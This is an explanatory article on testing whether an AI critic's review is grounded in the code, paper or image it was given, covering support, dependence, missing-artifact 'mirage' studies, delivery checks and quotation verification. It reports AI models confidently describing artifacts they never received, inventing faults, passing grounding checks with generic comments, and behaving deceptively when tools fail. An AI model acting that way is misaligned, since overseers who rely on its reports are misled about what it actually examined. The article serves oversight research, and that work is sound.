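# Checking that an AI critic's assessment is grounded in the artifact it was given

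## What it means for a critique to be grounded in its artifact

An AI critic is an AI model asked to find faults in a piece of work, or to assess or summarise it. The work under review is the artifact, which may be code, a scientific paper, an image, a report, or the record of an AI agent's actions. The critic's output is the critique, and the person or institution that acts on it is the overseer. AI critics are already used at scale. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) notes that AAAI-26, a large artificial intelligence conference, ran AI reviewers on all 22,977 submissions to its main track. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI code reviewer at the software company Atlassian writes more than 40,000 comments a month.

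People use critics because they lack the time or skill to examine every artifact themselves. This makes critics a natural tool for scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI work that people cannot fully evaluate unaided. But an overseer who reads only the critique relies on the critic to report what the artifact contains, and may be unable to tell whether something the critic describes is actually there.

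A critique is grounded when it has two properties, support and dependence. It has support if its factual claims follow from the artifact, and dependence if it would have been different had the artifact been different. A critique can have one property without the other.

### Five lines of code and four comments

Suppose the artifact is this Python function, which averages the scores in an open text file. The file has one score per row, with a blank row wherever a score is missing.

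```python
def average_score(file):
    rows = file.read().splitlines()
    if not rows:
        return None
    return sum(float(r) for r in rows if r) / len(rows)
```

For an empty file the function returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing". Otherwise it adds up the scores that are present and divides by the number of all rows, blank ones included. For the rows 80, blank and 100 it returns 60, although the average of the two actual scores is 90. A critic returns four comments:

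1. The division wrongly counts blank rows.
2. The function crashes on an empty file.
3. The SQL query is open to injection.
4. The function needs more tests.

Comment 1 is grounded, since the last line divides by `len(rows)`. The code contradicts comment 2, because the third and fourth lines handle the empty file. Comment 3 describes code that isn't there. SQL is a language for querying databases, and SQL injection is an attack that inserts commands into a query through user input, but this function has no query. Comment 4 is generic because it would fit almost any function.

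An overseer who knows some Python can sort these comments in a minute with the code in view, but has very little to go on without it. All four comments are short and confident, and comment 3 probably sounds the most urgent. Comment 3 is also realistic. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues describe a nearly identical case, in which a programmer had only changed a call so that it ran in the background, and the AI reviewer warned of SQL injection and recommended a fix. They called the warning "plausible in general", but it had no connection to the code. Reading the critique more closely would not have helped. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) report in *Mirage* that a model's description of an image it never received is, in isolation, indistinguishable from a description of a real one.

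### Support

The idea of support is older than AI critics. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources, with which human annotators judge whether a given source backs up what a model has written. For critiques, the *HalluJudge* definition is precise enough to work with. Split a comment into its separate claims c₁, …, cₙ and treat the artifact A as a collection of factual elements (for Atlassian, the contents of a code change). Then

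G(cᵢ) = 1 if at least one element of A directly supports cᵢ, and G(cᵢ) = 0 otherwise.

The evidence must fully entail the claim, so a partly correct claim scores 0. If any claim in a comment scores 0, the whole comment counts as ungrounded.

The last rule, which requires every claim to be supported, is harsh on long critiques. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a critique with ten claims passes only about 60% of the time. One reason for the rule is that an overseer without the artifact cannot tell which claim is unsupported, and may act on that one. But the rule also puts a careful review with one slip in the same class as a review of an imagined program. It seems worth reporting both the yes-or-no verdict and the share of supported claims. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues had their AI judges use a five-step scale, because a comment may mix supported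 and unsupported claims.

Splitting a comment into claims also means identifying what it takes for granted. Comment 3 presupposes, without stating it, that the function contains an SQL query, and that presupposition is false. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reviews of scientific papers. It reconstructs the explicit and implicit premises of each criticism, and under its stricter scoring the criticism fails if any premise is false. Its annotators found that 15.2% of the weaknesses listed in human reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, were incorrect or rested on incorrect premises. Human reviewers make this mistake too, so an editor who trusts a referee's report without opening the paper runs a similar risk.

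Whether a claim about an artifact is grounded depends on what the artifact contains, which is a separate question from what is true of the world. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful to the text. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction, under which factuality needs an outside reference, while hallucination concerns whether a response matches the evidence the model was meant to use. A critic may still bring in outside knowledge, as in "The text gives 2001, and the correct year is 1998", which describes the text accurately and then corrects it. But the claim "The text gives 1998" is ungrounded, even though 1998 is the correct year.

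### Dependence

The artifact supports comment 4, since the five lines contain no tests. A checker that looks only for support therefore has no reason to reject the comment, even though it is no evidence that the critic read the function.

What comment 4 lacks is dependence. AI models often give varying answers to the same request, so the comparison has to be between probabilities and not between single outputs. Let A′ be the artifact with one relevant feature changed. A comment c depends on that feature if the change alters how likely the critic is to write it:

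P(c | A) ≠ P(c | A′).

Suppose a programmer corrects the last line so that it divides by the number of scores present. A critic that had read the code should now drop comment 1. Comment 4 would still apply after the correction, and even if the programmer replaced the whole function with one that sorts names.

The nearest published definition is for citations in answers from systems that look up documents. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital gives the same output whether it got "Berlin" from the document it cites or already had the answer and looked for a document that agreed.

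Dependence is thus a fact about how the critic produced its critique, and readers can't determine it from the critique's text alone. Even comment 1 could be a lucky guess by a critic that warns about blank rows whenever it sees an averaging function.

To see how often this happens with citations, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere built for answering from documents. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source and added them, without context, to the end of other documents. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when the model had already marked it as relevant but had not cited it. The researchers interpret this as the model finding sources for answers it already had. They tested only this model, and they acknowledge that the test assumes the inserted text does not itself change how the model reaches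 its answer.

The simplest way to measure whether critiques are grounded is to attach each review to the wrong paper and see how much its agreement with human reviewers falls. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this with comments by OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* On papers from Nature-family journals, 30.85% of GPT-4's points overlapped with those of an individual human reviewer. After the reviews were shuffled among papers in the same journal and category, the overlap fell to 0.43%. On ICLR papers it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%. So most of the agreement with human reviewers came from comments specific to the paper. However, these are averages, and they don't show whether any particular comment is grounded. The overlap measure also ignores points that no human reviewer raised, which could include a good deal of generic advice. Liang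 and colleagues observed that GPT-4 tended to ask for experiments on more datasets.

Without a test of whether a critique depends on its artifact, a critic can do well by being vague. Benchmarks face the same problem. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which scores how well models' answers stick to a supplied document, warns that such a metric "can be 'hacked'" and disqualifies answers that are fully grounded but do not meaningfully address the request. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), an earlier version, gives the example of a request for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy as set out in a document. The disqualified answer contained none of the document's specific points, such as cost or harm to wildlife.

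Peer review shows the same pattern. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) checked reviews of 30 ICLR papers for false statements about the paper. They expected AI reviews to do worse, but counted an average of 0.32 false statements per human review and between 0.03 and 0.17 per AI review, depending on the model. One explanation they offer is that the AI reviewers engaged with the papers more superficially and so made fewer specific claims that could be wrong. Before checking, they had set aside about a quarter of all the claims as too generic to verify. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason not to take a low rate of false claims as proof of careful reading. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes an AI system at ICLR 2025 that gave reviewers feedback on their reviews and looked for vague comments as well as misunderstandings of the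 paper.

The four comments fall out as follows.

| Comment | Support | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Division counts blank rows | Yes | Yes, if the critic drops it once the division is fixed |
| 2. Crashes on an empty file | No, the code contradicts it | Possibly, as a misreading of the real code |
| 3. SQL injection | No, there is no SQL | Unlikely, as nothing in the code corresponds to it |
| 4. Needs more tests | Yes, there are none | No |

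### Grounded, right, complete and useful

A grounded critique can still be mistaken. Comment 1 contains a fact, that the division counts blank rows, and a judgement, that this is an error. If the school's policy is to count a missing score as zero, the function is correct and the judgement is wrong. The comment would still be grounded, because it describes the code accurately.

Duarte and colleagues make the same distinction. They count a false statement about a paper's contents as a hallucination, such as the complaint that a method "has not been evaluated on open-source LLMs" when the paper reports those experiments. They don't count doubtful interpretations, assumptions or reasoning. They also give reviewers the benefit of the doubt whenever a claim could plausibly come from misunderstanding, so their counts are best read as a minimum. This leniency could excuse comment 2, since a hasty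 reader could easily miss the third line. Under the *HalluJudge* definition, comment 2 fails regardless. That seems the better policy for an overseer who has not seen the code, because a false description is equally misleading whether the critic invented it or read too hastily. A critique that describes the artifact correctly but reasons badly is still wrong, but it gives the overseer true premises from which to argue with it.

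A critic can also reach a correct verdict for ungrounded reasons. *AesCanvas* (2026), a benchmark for image critiques, reports a 100-case audit in which the specialist model ArtiMuse gave 21 correct labels, only 3 of them with grounded reasons. *GRACE* (2026), which checks each step of models' reasoning over a supplied text, found that 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the right answer. Sometimes the model had substituted remembered knowledge that happened to be true, and sometimes it corrected itself later. An overseer who validates a critic by its record of correct verdicts therefore learns little about its reasons.

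A criticism can also be right about the artifact without being worth reading. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of papers, first for correctness, then, if correct, for significance, and then for whether they came with enough evidence. An AI reviewer based on GPT-5.2 raised more incorrect points than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, but its correct points were more often significant and well evidenced, a pattern that a single quality score would have hidden.

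Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) separate the same properties on a larger scale in *PaperCritic*. They call a criticism sound if its premises are correct, and substantive if it raises a real concern about a main claim of the paper. Of about 23,000 criticisms by people and by AI, 27.1% were both, 27.9% were sound but not substantive, and 45.0% were not sound. An AI model assigned these labels, and it agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. The 45.0% is not a rate of ungrounded criticism, because soundness depends on general knowledge of the field as well as the paper, and the "not sound" group includes criticisms the model was unsure about.

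Completeness, finally, concerns what the critique leaves out. The standard measure of it is recall, the share of real faults that the critic flags. Accuracy is measured separately by precision, the share of flagged items that are real faults. If the division is the only fault in the five-line function, the four comments have a recall of 100% and a precision of 25%. Current models also tend to have higher recall than precision when they critique papers. In the *PaperCritic* tests, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, recovered 73.8% of the known serious concerns, but only 29.3% of the points it raised were both sound and substantive. An author can check such a list against the paper and discard the weak points, but an overseer who has only the list cannot.

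## Critics that never received the artifact they describe

A critic's assessment cannot depend on an artifact the critic never received. When an upload fails or a link does not open, the critic may still write a critique of an imagined artifact, one it has made up from the wording of the request. In research on images, the term for an imagined artifact is "mirage", which comes from the *Mirage* study that Asadi and colleagues at Stanford published in March 2026.

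In an ordinary hallucination, a model adds false details to its account of something it received, such as an extra object in a photograph. In a mirage, the model received no photograph, but its whole account assumes that it did. Some of its statements may still be true. For example, a model that describes a chest X-ray it never received as normal will be right whenever the X-ray would have been normal.

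### Questions about images that were not there

The study's main test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as medical scans, street scenes, circuit diagrams and handwriting. The researchers sent each question as text with no image. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" A good answer would point out that there is no X-ray. GPT-5 judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of answers that did neither.

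The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all had high rates, confidently describing the absent images more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers then added a kind of instruction common in evaluations, telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, and most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The instruction seems to have worked as an assurance that an image was there, rather than making the models check for one.

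These rates depend on an AI judge and a rough criterion. A hedged description of a non-existent image doesn't count as a mirage, while a refusal on other grounds could. But the individual answers leave little doubt that the problem is real. Without receiving an image, Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas license plate, "BYR 3342", and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, both with textbook detail. An overseer could notice the problem by comparing the two answers, but usually has only one answer to look at.

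The inventions also lean towards disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a medical image that was never supplied, 200 times for each of five image types, including skin moles, brain scans and heart traces. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment came up often. The prompt stated that one image was attached, imitating the information that software adds to real uploads, so the experiment shows what this model produces when it is falsely told that an image is attached. A critic asked to find faults in a missing program might similarly lean towards serious faults, though the study did not test that.

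### Good scores without the artifact

An overseer might hope to catch such a critic by testing it on cases with known answers. The Stanford results suggest that this can fail. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six standard benchmarks without the images or videos, and computed

mirage score = (accuracy without the image ÷ accuracy with the image) × 100%.

Without the images, for example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of 1,042 microscopy questions (43.8%). With the images it scored 61.5%, so its mirage score was 71%. The models' mirage scores averaged 70–80% across the six benchmarks. Scores ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

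Part of any such score is luck, because most of these questions are multiple choice, and a model that guesses at random among five options gets a fifth of them right on average. The rest comes from clues in the wording, general medical knowledge, patterns in how people write test questions, and possibly test questions that leaked into the training data.

To see how far such clues can go, the researchers took a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a language model that cannot process images. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The model had learned patterns in one benchmark, which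 the radiologists had presumably not studied, so its score does not make it a good radiologist. But anyone who judged it by its score and explanations would have concluded that it could interpret X-rays.

The usual way to find questions that a model can answer without the image is to tell it that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. When the Stanford group did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they removed the image without saying so. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, the model did better in 23 subject categories when it wasn't told that the image was missing, and worse in only five. The researchers suggest that when the model answers as if an image were present, it uses hidden patterns that it does not use when told to guess. They call this explanation inferential, and a simpler one is possible, such as the extra instruction making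 the model reason less carefully. In both cases, an evaluator measuring how well a critic can do without the artifact should remove the artifact and leave the rest of the request unchanged.

### Later models

Newer models have not reliably done better. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar test on GPT-5.2 Thinking, released that December. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and found that the model still attempted an answer in 88.8% of cases, against 34.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI traced part of the increase to prompts with strict formats, such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to mention that the chart is missing. With looser formats the rate was 54%, against 34.1% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, so strict formats explain much of the increase but not all of it.

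*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, covering 14 models. The test paired each question with four images: the right one, a wrong one of the same kind, a wrong one of a different kind, and a plain black one. The paper reports mirage rates of 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 68.9% for Kimi-K3 and 72.6% for GPT-5.4. These are shares of all inputs, including the quarter that had the right image, so the highest possible rate is 75%. As shares of only the inputs with a wrong or black image, the three rates are about 76%, 92% and 97%.

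This test is harder than Phantom-0, and its figures look worse. Two thirds of the invalid inputs were real images, and a question about one patient's chest X-ray may fit another patient's so closely that the model can't detect the mix-up. Still, people send critics the wrong file, such as last week's version of a program, and a critic that never detects the error will confidently review that file.

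### Reviews of incomplete papers

Critics of text can fail in the same way. In the clearest experiment, *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested three systems for reviewing scientific papers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The systems were Liang and colleagues' review system (called LLM Review in the paper); the reviewing component of AI Scientist, a system for automating research; and AgentReview, which simulates peer review.

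The researchers first submitted an empty paper. LLM Review wrote a fluent review saying that the paper "presents a novel methodology" and was well written. The other two systems detected that the paper was empty. Since all three used the same model, the difference must have come from the prompts and software around it.

Recognising an empty paper was an easy test. Ye and colleagues then gave the systems increasing portions of real submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference. Given only a title, all three systems produced reviews with ratings. The table shows the average ratings on a ten-point scale, with the reported spread.

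| What the system received | LLM Review | AI Scientist | AgentReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 ± 0.98 | 2.96 ± 0.28 | 4.83 ± 0.60 |
| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 ± 0.58 | 3.36 ± 0.80 | 5.76 ± 0.42 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 ± 0.60 | 3.41 ± 0.91 | 5.82 ± 0.38 |

Adding everything after the introduction, which normally includes the methods and results, raised the average rating by 0.23 points for LLM Review and by at most 0.06 for the other two. The researchers report that title-only submissions were rated at least as high as 42% of full papers. They repeated the comparison with three open models in place of GPT-4o, and each rated the introduction alone at more than 95% of the full paper's rating. Llama 3.1 70B rated the introduction alone slightly higher than the full paper.

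Some of this has an innocent explanation, since an abstract and introduction normally summarise the results and a human reviewer might also reach much the same rating from them. Similar averages could also hide changes to individual papers' ratings, with some rising and others falling once the system had the full text. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. Even so, the table shows that these ratings gave an editor almost no warning that most of a paper was missing.

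### How an artifact goes missing

In the simplest case, an upload fails or the user forgets the attachment. When a critic runs inside a larger system, the artifact can be lost at more points. Asadi and colleagues point out that software can omit an image when it calls the model, or drop it between one AI component and the next, and that the final report then gives no sign that the image was missing.

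Links often cause this problem. A user who pastes the address of an essay may assume that the critic has opened it, but the critic may have no browser, or the page may require a login. OpenAI tested a similar case with questions that required browsing while every call to the browsing tool returned an error. It classed GPT-5.2 Thinking's behaviour as deceptive in 9.1% of these cases, far less often than when images were missing. A plausible reason is that a broken tool returns an error message, while the model gets no such signal when an image is missing. If so, software that passes artifacts to a critic should report a failed upload to the critic instead of sending the request without the file.

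A critic may also receive only part of the artifact. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and some systems silently cut off the end of a long document. Parsers, the programs that extract text from formats such as PDF, can also lose content. The one in LLM Review passes on a paper's title, abstract, main text, and figure and table captions. A caption such as "Accuracy improves with model size" is enough for a critic to discuss a graph it never received. Ye and colleagues name incomplete and improperly parsed papers as causes of hallucinated reviews.

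Missing artifacts matter mainly because critics often don't report them. One reason is that the request presupposes the artifact. "Review the attached code" implies that there is code. The Stanford group found that models in consumer apps detected missing images more often than the same companies' models did when software called them directly, which suggests that the apps have some protection. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt raised the apps' mirage rates to levels similar to the high rates of direct calls, apparently by disabling that protection. Automated pipelines are likely to include such lines, because a program often writes the prompt before anyone knows whether the upload worked.

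Training is another reason critics describe artifacts they never received. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that most scoreboards reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 40% chance of being right averages 0.4 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". This holds whether or not the model has the image. The training data may also lack examples of missing artifacts. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) makes this point about models that answer questions about images, and shows that further training can make them decline much more often.

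A more capable model does not necessarily ask for information it lacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) notes that the model sought much less context than GPT-5.2 on health questions, and lists this as a weakness when information may be missing.

### Checking that the artifact arrived

The overseer usually has the original artifact, so software can compare it with what the critic received. This way, no one has to read the artifact or rely on the critic to notice that it is missing. Most of these delivery checks are supported by simple reasoning rather than experiments with AI critics.

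The easiest check is to compare lengths. Model providers typically report how many tokens, or short pieces of text, each request contained. If a 40-page paper comes to only 2,000 tokens, most of it is missing. A hash, which is a short code computed from a file, is more exact because changing even one character of the file changes the code. If the hashes of the file sent and the file received match, the file arrived intact. But a parser may damage the text afterwards, and comparing hashes can't reveal this because the parsed text never matches the PDF exactly. The overseer has to count words, tables and figures instead. Once the parsed text is known to be complete, a second hash can confirm that all of it went into the critic's prompt.

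An AI agent that reviews a large collection of files usually chooses which ones to open. The useful evidence is a log of the files it opened, which should come from the software that runs the agent's tools because the agent's own statement that it read a file needs checking too. The log should include errors and the line numbers displayed, since an agent may open a 3,000-line file and display only the first 200 lines.

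Another option is to insert a random string into a copy of the artifact and ask the critic to repeat it. Eight characters drawn from 26 letters and ten digits allow about 2.8 trillion strings, so a correct answer is almost certainly not a guess. However, it only shows that the part of the artifact containing the string arrived. A string on the last page can reveal that a document was cut short, but not that its middle is missing, and a parser that drops tables will still pass on a string in the main text. It therefore makes sense to use several strings and to put one inside a table. For an image, the string has to be part of the picture itself, since the file name could arrive without the picture.

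The request should also allow the critic to report that it cannot make an assessment. If the output format requires a score from 1 to 10, a critic without the paper has to invent one. Adding the value "not assessable", with a space for the reason, gives it an alternative. Miah and colleagues tested a version of this by requiring each model to state whether the image was related to the question, unrelated or blank. The mirage rate, as a share of invalid inputs, fell from about 76% to 15% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from about 97% to 24% for GPT-5.4. Some weaker models improved much less. Gemma3-4B's rate fell only from about 99% to 81%, and BLIP2's did not fall. One small model, Phi-3.5-Vision, had a low mirage rate because it labelled nearly everything unrelated, so fewer than half its labels were correct. An overseer should therefore test the option on some requests with the artifact removed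 and some with it present.

### Questions about random places

Most of these checks look in the software for signs that the artifact was delivered. It is also possible to quiz the critic on the artifact's contents. A program picks random places in the text and turns each into a question, for instance by blanking out a number in a sentence and asking what it was. The critic has to answer from what it has already received, without opening the file again.

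Suppose the critic received a fraction f of the artifact and always answers correctly about that part. On the rest it guesses right with probability g. A random question concerns the part it received with probability f, and otherwise the critic has to guess, so it answers correctly with probability f + (1 − f)g. If the questions are independent, it passes all k of them with probability

P(pass) = (f + (1 − f)g)ᵏ.

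A critic that received half the artifact, and guesses right a fifth of the time on questions about the rest, has a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 chance of answering each question correctly. Its chance of passing a test of eight questions is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%.

The result depends heavily on how guessable the questions are and how much is missing, as these figures for eight questions show.

| Share of the artifact received | Passes if g = 0.2 | Passes if g = 0.7 |
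|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0003% | 5.8% |
| Half | 1.7% | 27% |
| Nine tenths | 51% | 78% |

The right-hand column is a realistic worry because models could answer many benchmark questions without the images. "What is the third value in the second table?" is a good question for this purpose, and "Which programming language is this?" is a bad one. The overseer can estimate g beforehand by asking a model the same questions without giving it the artifact. As with the benchmarks, the request should not mention that anything is missing.

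The bottom row shows that a few random questions often miss small gaps. With g = 0.2, it takes 36 questions to bring the pass rate below 5% for a critic that missed a tenth of the artifact. Comparing lengths or hashes works better for small gaps.

The formula also assumes that the critic never wrongly answers a question about text it has received. If it gets 98% of these questions right, a critic with the whole artifact still fails the eight-question test about 15% of the time. Allowing one wrong answer cuts this failure rate to about 1%, but it raises the pass rate of the critic with half the artifact from 1.7% to about 11%. More questions would improve both figures.

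### Automatic detectors for images

Random questions are awkward to use with images, which have no sentences to sample. Researchers have instead built detectors that estimate whether an image fits the question.

Miah and colleagues call theirs TC-LIA, for text-conditioned layer-wise internal alignment. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common form, so that a program can calculate how similar a picture and a sentence are. CLIP divides an image into patches and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, TC-LIA compares the patches with the question and averages the similarity of the ten closest. If the image is relevant, this similarity should increase in the later layers, where the patches come to represent recognisable content. The detector then computes

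score = 0.50 × final similarity + 0.25 × late average + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope.

The final similarity compares the whole image with the question. The late average covers the second half of the layers. The gain is how far the late average exceeds the average for the first half, and the slope is the trend across all layers. If the score is too low, the system declines to answer. A separate pixel check catches blank images.

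TC-LIA needs no access to the model that will answer the question, and can run before it. It sorted 83.5% of inputs correctly as related, unrelated or blank. Its mirage rate was 7.5% of all inputs, so it let through about one in ten of the invalid ones. The researchers also combined it with other signals, including the answering model's judgement of the image. That raised accuracy to 84.5–88.4%, depending on the model, and lowered the mirage rate to 5.9–7.2%.

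TC-LIA has a serious weakness that the averages obscure. It can distinguish an X-ray from a street scene, but it cannot detect that an X-ray belongs to the wrong patient. When both images were chest X-rays from ReXVQA, its AUROC was 0.497. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random matching pair above a random mismatched one, so 0.5 is chance. File names and hashes are far better suited to catching this kind of mix-up. The layer-by-layer analysis also did not improve detection in one comparison, where the final similarity alone had an AUROC of 0.824 and the full score had 0.814.

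Signals from the answer itself did worse. Measuring how much the meaning varied across repeated samples of a model's answer gave an AUROC of 0.606, and checking whether rephrased questions got consistent answers gave 0.550. Miah and colleagues' explanation is that the fault is in the input and can't be detected from the generated text. This fits the Stanford finding that a mirage looks like any other description.

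A second type of detector uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on its way to an answer. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. The researchers ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if the model chose the same answer both times and used similar words, and as not mirage-like if, without the image, the model said it was uncertain or could not answer.

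The researchers also rephrased questions until the same image produced both kinds of answer, to keep the probes from simply learning which topics or phrasings go with mirages. Probes trained on these matched examples, using only the activations from the run with the image, were right up to 81% of the time on separate test examples. Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image did best. They reached 98.3% on radiology questions for Ovis, but only 57% in one setting with expert medical questions. The highest figures may partly reflect the labels, which the researchers also made by comparing the two runs.

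Ben-Levi and colleagues think the uneven results point to two kinds of mirage. In one, the model builds something like a false image internally. In the other, it answers from the text and ignores vision altogether. They present this as a hypothesis and have not yet altered the activations to see whether the answers change. A more basic obstacle for most overseers is that the probes need access to a model's internals, which the companies behind the leading commercial models do not normally provide.

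### Delivery does not prove use

The *Mirage Probes* data also show why delivering the image is not enough. Ben-Levi and colleagues labelled only answers from runs in which the model had the image. Excluding cases too ambiguous to label, 2,969 of the radiology examples were mirage-like, meaning that the model gave much the same answer as it did without the image, and 239 were not. Some of the mirage-like answers may still have drawn on the image and happened to match what the model would have guessed. The labels, which the researchers call heuristic, cannot identify which ones did.

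The same is true of critics of text and code. A critic could receive the five-line averaging function in full, repeat a random string from its last line, answer questions about what it divides by, and still comment only that the function needs more tests.

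## Requiring a quotation, a line number or a test that runs

An overseer can require a critic to support every comment with evidence from the artifact. A quotation is the easiest evidence to check, because a program can search the artifact for the quoted words almost instantly. A test that runs takes more work, but it can answer questions that a quotation can't.

### Searching for the quoted words

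The critic returns each comment together with the passage it concerns, copied word for word. OpenAI used a format like this for CriticGPT, a model it trained to find faults in code. A program then searches for the passage in the overseer's own copy of the artifact. A minimal version in Python looks like this:

```python
def tidy(text):
    text = text.replace("“", '"').replace("”", '"').replace("’", "'")
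    return " ".join(text.split())

def quotation_found(quotation, artifact):
    q = tidy(quotation)
    return len(q) >= 20 and q in tidy(artifact)
```

The first function straightens curly quotation marks and turns every run of spaces or line breaks into one space, so a sentence that spans two lines still matches. Text from a PDF usually needs more repair, such as rejoining words hyphenated across lines. Python treats an empty string as part of every string, so without the 20-character minimum a critic could pass by quoting nothing.

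Too much tidying can make different passages match. If the program deleted all punctuation, `x == -1` would match `x == 1`. Approximate matching has the same problem. If a critic quotes "the drug did not reduce mortality in older patients" from a paper but leaves out "not", eight of the nine words still match, so a program that tolerates one missing word will accept a quotation with the opposite meaning.

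If the search fails, the program can drop the comment, return it to the critic or flag it for the overseer. Dropping it saves the most time but loses some good comments, since a critic can miscopy a variable name and still be right about the fault. Returning it lets the critic correct the quotation, but also lets it look for any passage that will pass the search. Flagging it helps little if the overseer doesn't have the artifact open. A sensible policy might be to return a comment once, drop it if the search fails again, and count the failures. If many quotations fail at once, the critic may have received a different version of the artifact.

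Line numbers are weaker evidence than quotations. In a 3,000-line file, every number from 1 to 3,000 points to something, so a program can reject only numbers outside that range. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, has published a list of 36 worthless AI-generated reports, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl* (2025). One of them gives a file and line number in its title, "Buffer Overflow in WebSocket Handshake (lib/ws.c:1287)". Line numbers are still useful alongside quotations because they help a person find the passage and distinguish between identical lines.

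### What the search can decide

A quotation may be missing from the artifact, may appear there without supporting the comment, or may appear there and support it. String matching can detect only the first case. Distinguishing the other two requires understanding both the quotation and the comment.

The four comments on the averaging function show how much this leaves open. The table gives a quotation the critic might attach to each.

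| Comment | Quotation | Found? | Supports the comment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Division counts blank rows | `return sum(float(r) for r in rows if r) / len(rows)` | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Crashes on an empty file | `return sum(float(r) for r in rows if r) / len(rows)` | Yes | No, because earlier lines handle the empty file |
| 3. SQL injection | `cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM scores")` | No | No |
| 4. Needs more tests | `def average_score(file):` | Yes | No, it is irrelevant |

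The search removes only comment 3, and only because the critic invented a query. The comment would have passed if the critic had instead quoted `rows = file.read().splitlines()` as the place where dangerous input enters. Similarly, the SQL injection warning that Tantithamthavorn and colleagues describe named `getUserId()`, which does appear in the code change, but the change contained no query.

A stricter rule would catch this. The overseer can specify what the critic must quote for each type of fault, such as the query itself for SQL injection. The critic would then have no real query to quote for Comment 3. No such rule can be met for Comment 4, because it is about missing tests and there is nothing to quote.

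Like a random string, a long, distinctive quotation is also good evidence that the passage reached the critic. The exception is a published artifact, such as a well-known paper or open-source program, which the model may have memorised in training. A critic of curl could conceivably quote a line from an old version without having received the new one.

### Real quotations that mislead

Comment 2 quotes the code out of context. The last line divides by `len(rows)`, which would crash the program if there were no rows, so the quotation looks convincing by itself. The overseer also needs to see the two lines above it, which return `None` in that case. Software can display the surrounding lines automatically, which would be enough here, but in a large program the line that prevents the crash may be in another file.

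Sometimes the artifact itself is misleading. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg gives an example from an AI tool's report on curl. A comment above a function said the function would store its result in a certain argument "if one is provided". The tool quoted the comment, along with code that always writes to the argument, and concluded that omitting the argument would crash the program. Both quotations were accurate, and the comment did contradict the code. But the argument was required, so the curl developers corrected the comment and left the code unchanged.

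Quotations can also be trivial. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asks how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The model answers that in the novel *The Choice*, Gabby is in a coma for three months. It attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", but none to "three months". Two standard measures can help expose this: citation precision, the share of citations that are correct, and citation recall, the share of statements that have a correct citation. The answer about Gabby could have perfect precision even though its central fact has no citation. A critic can likewise fill a review with accurate quotations without giving any for its most serious accusation.

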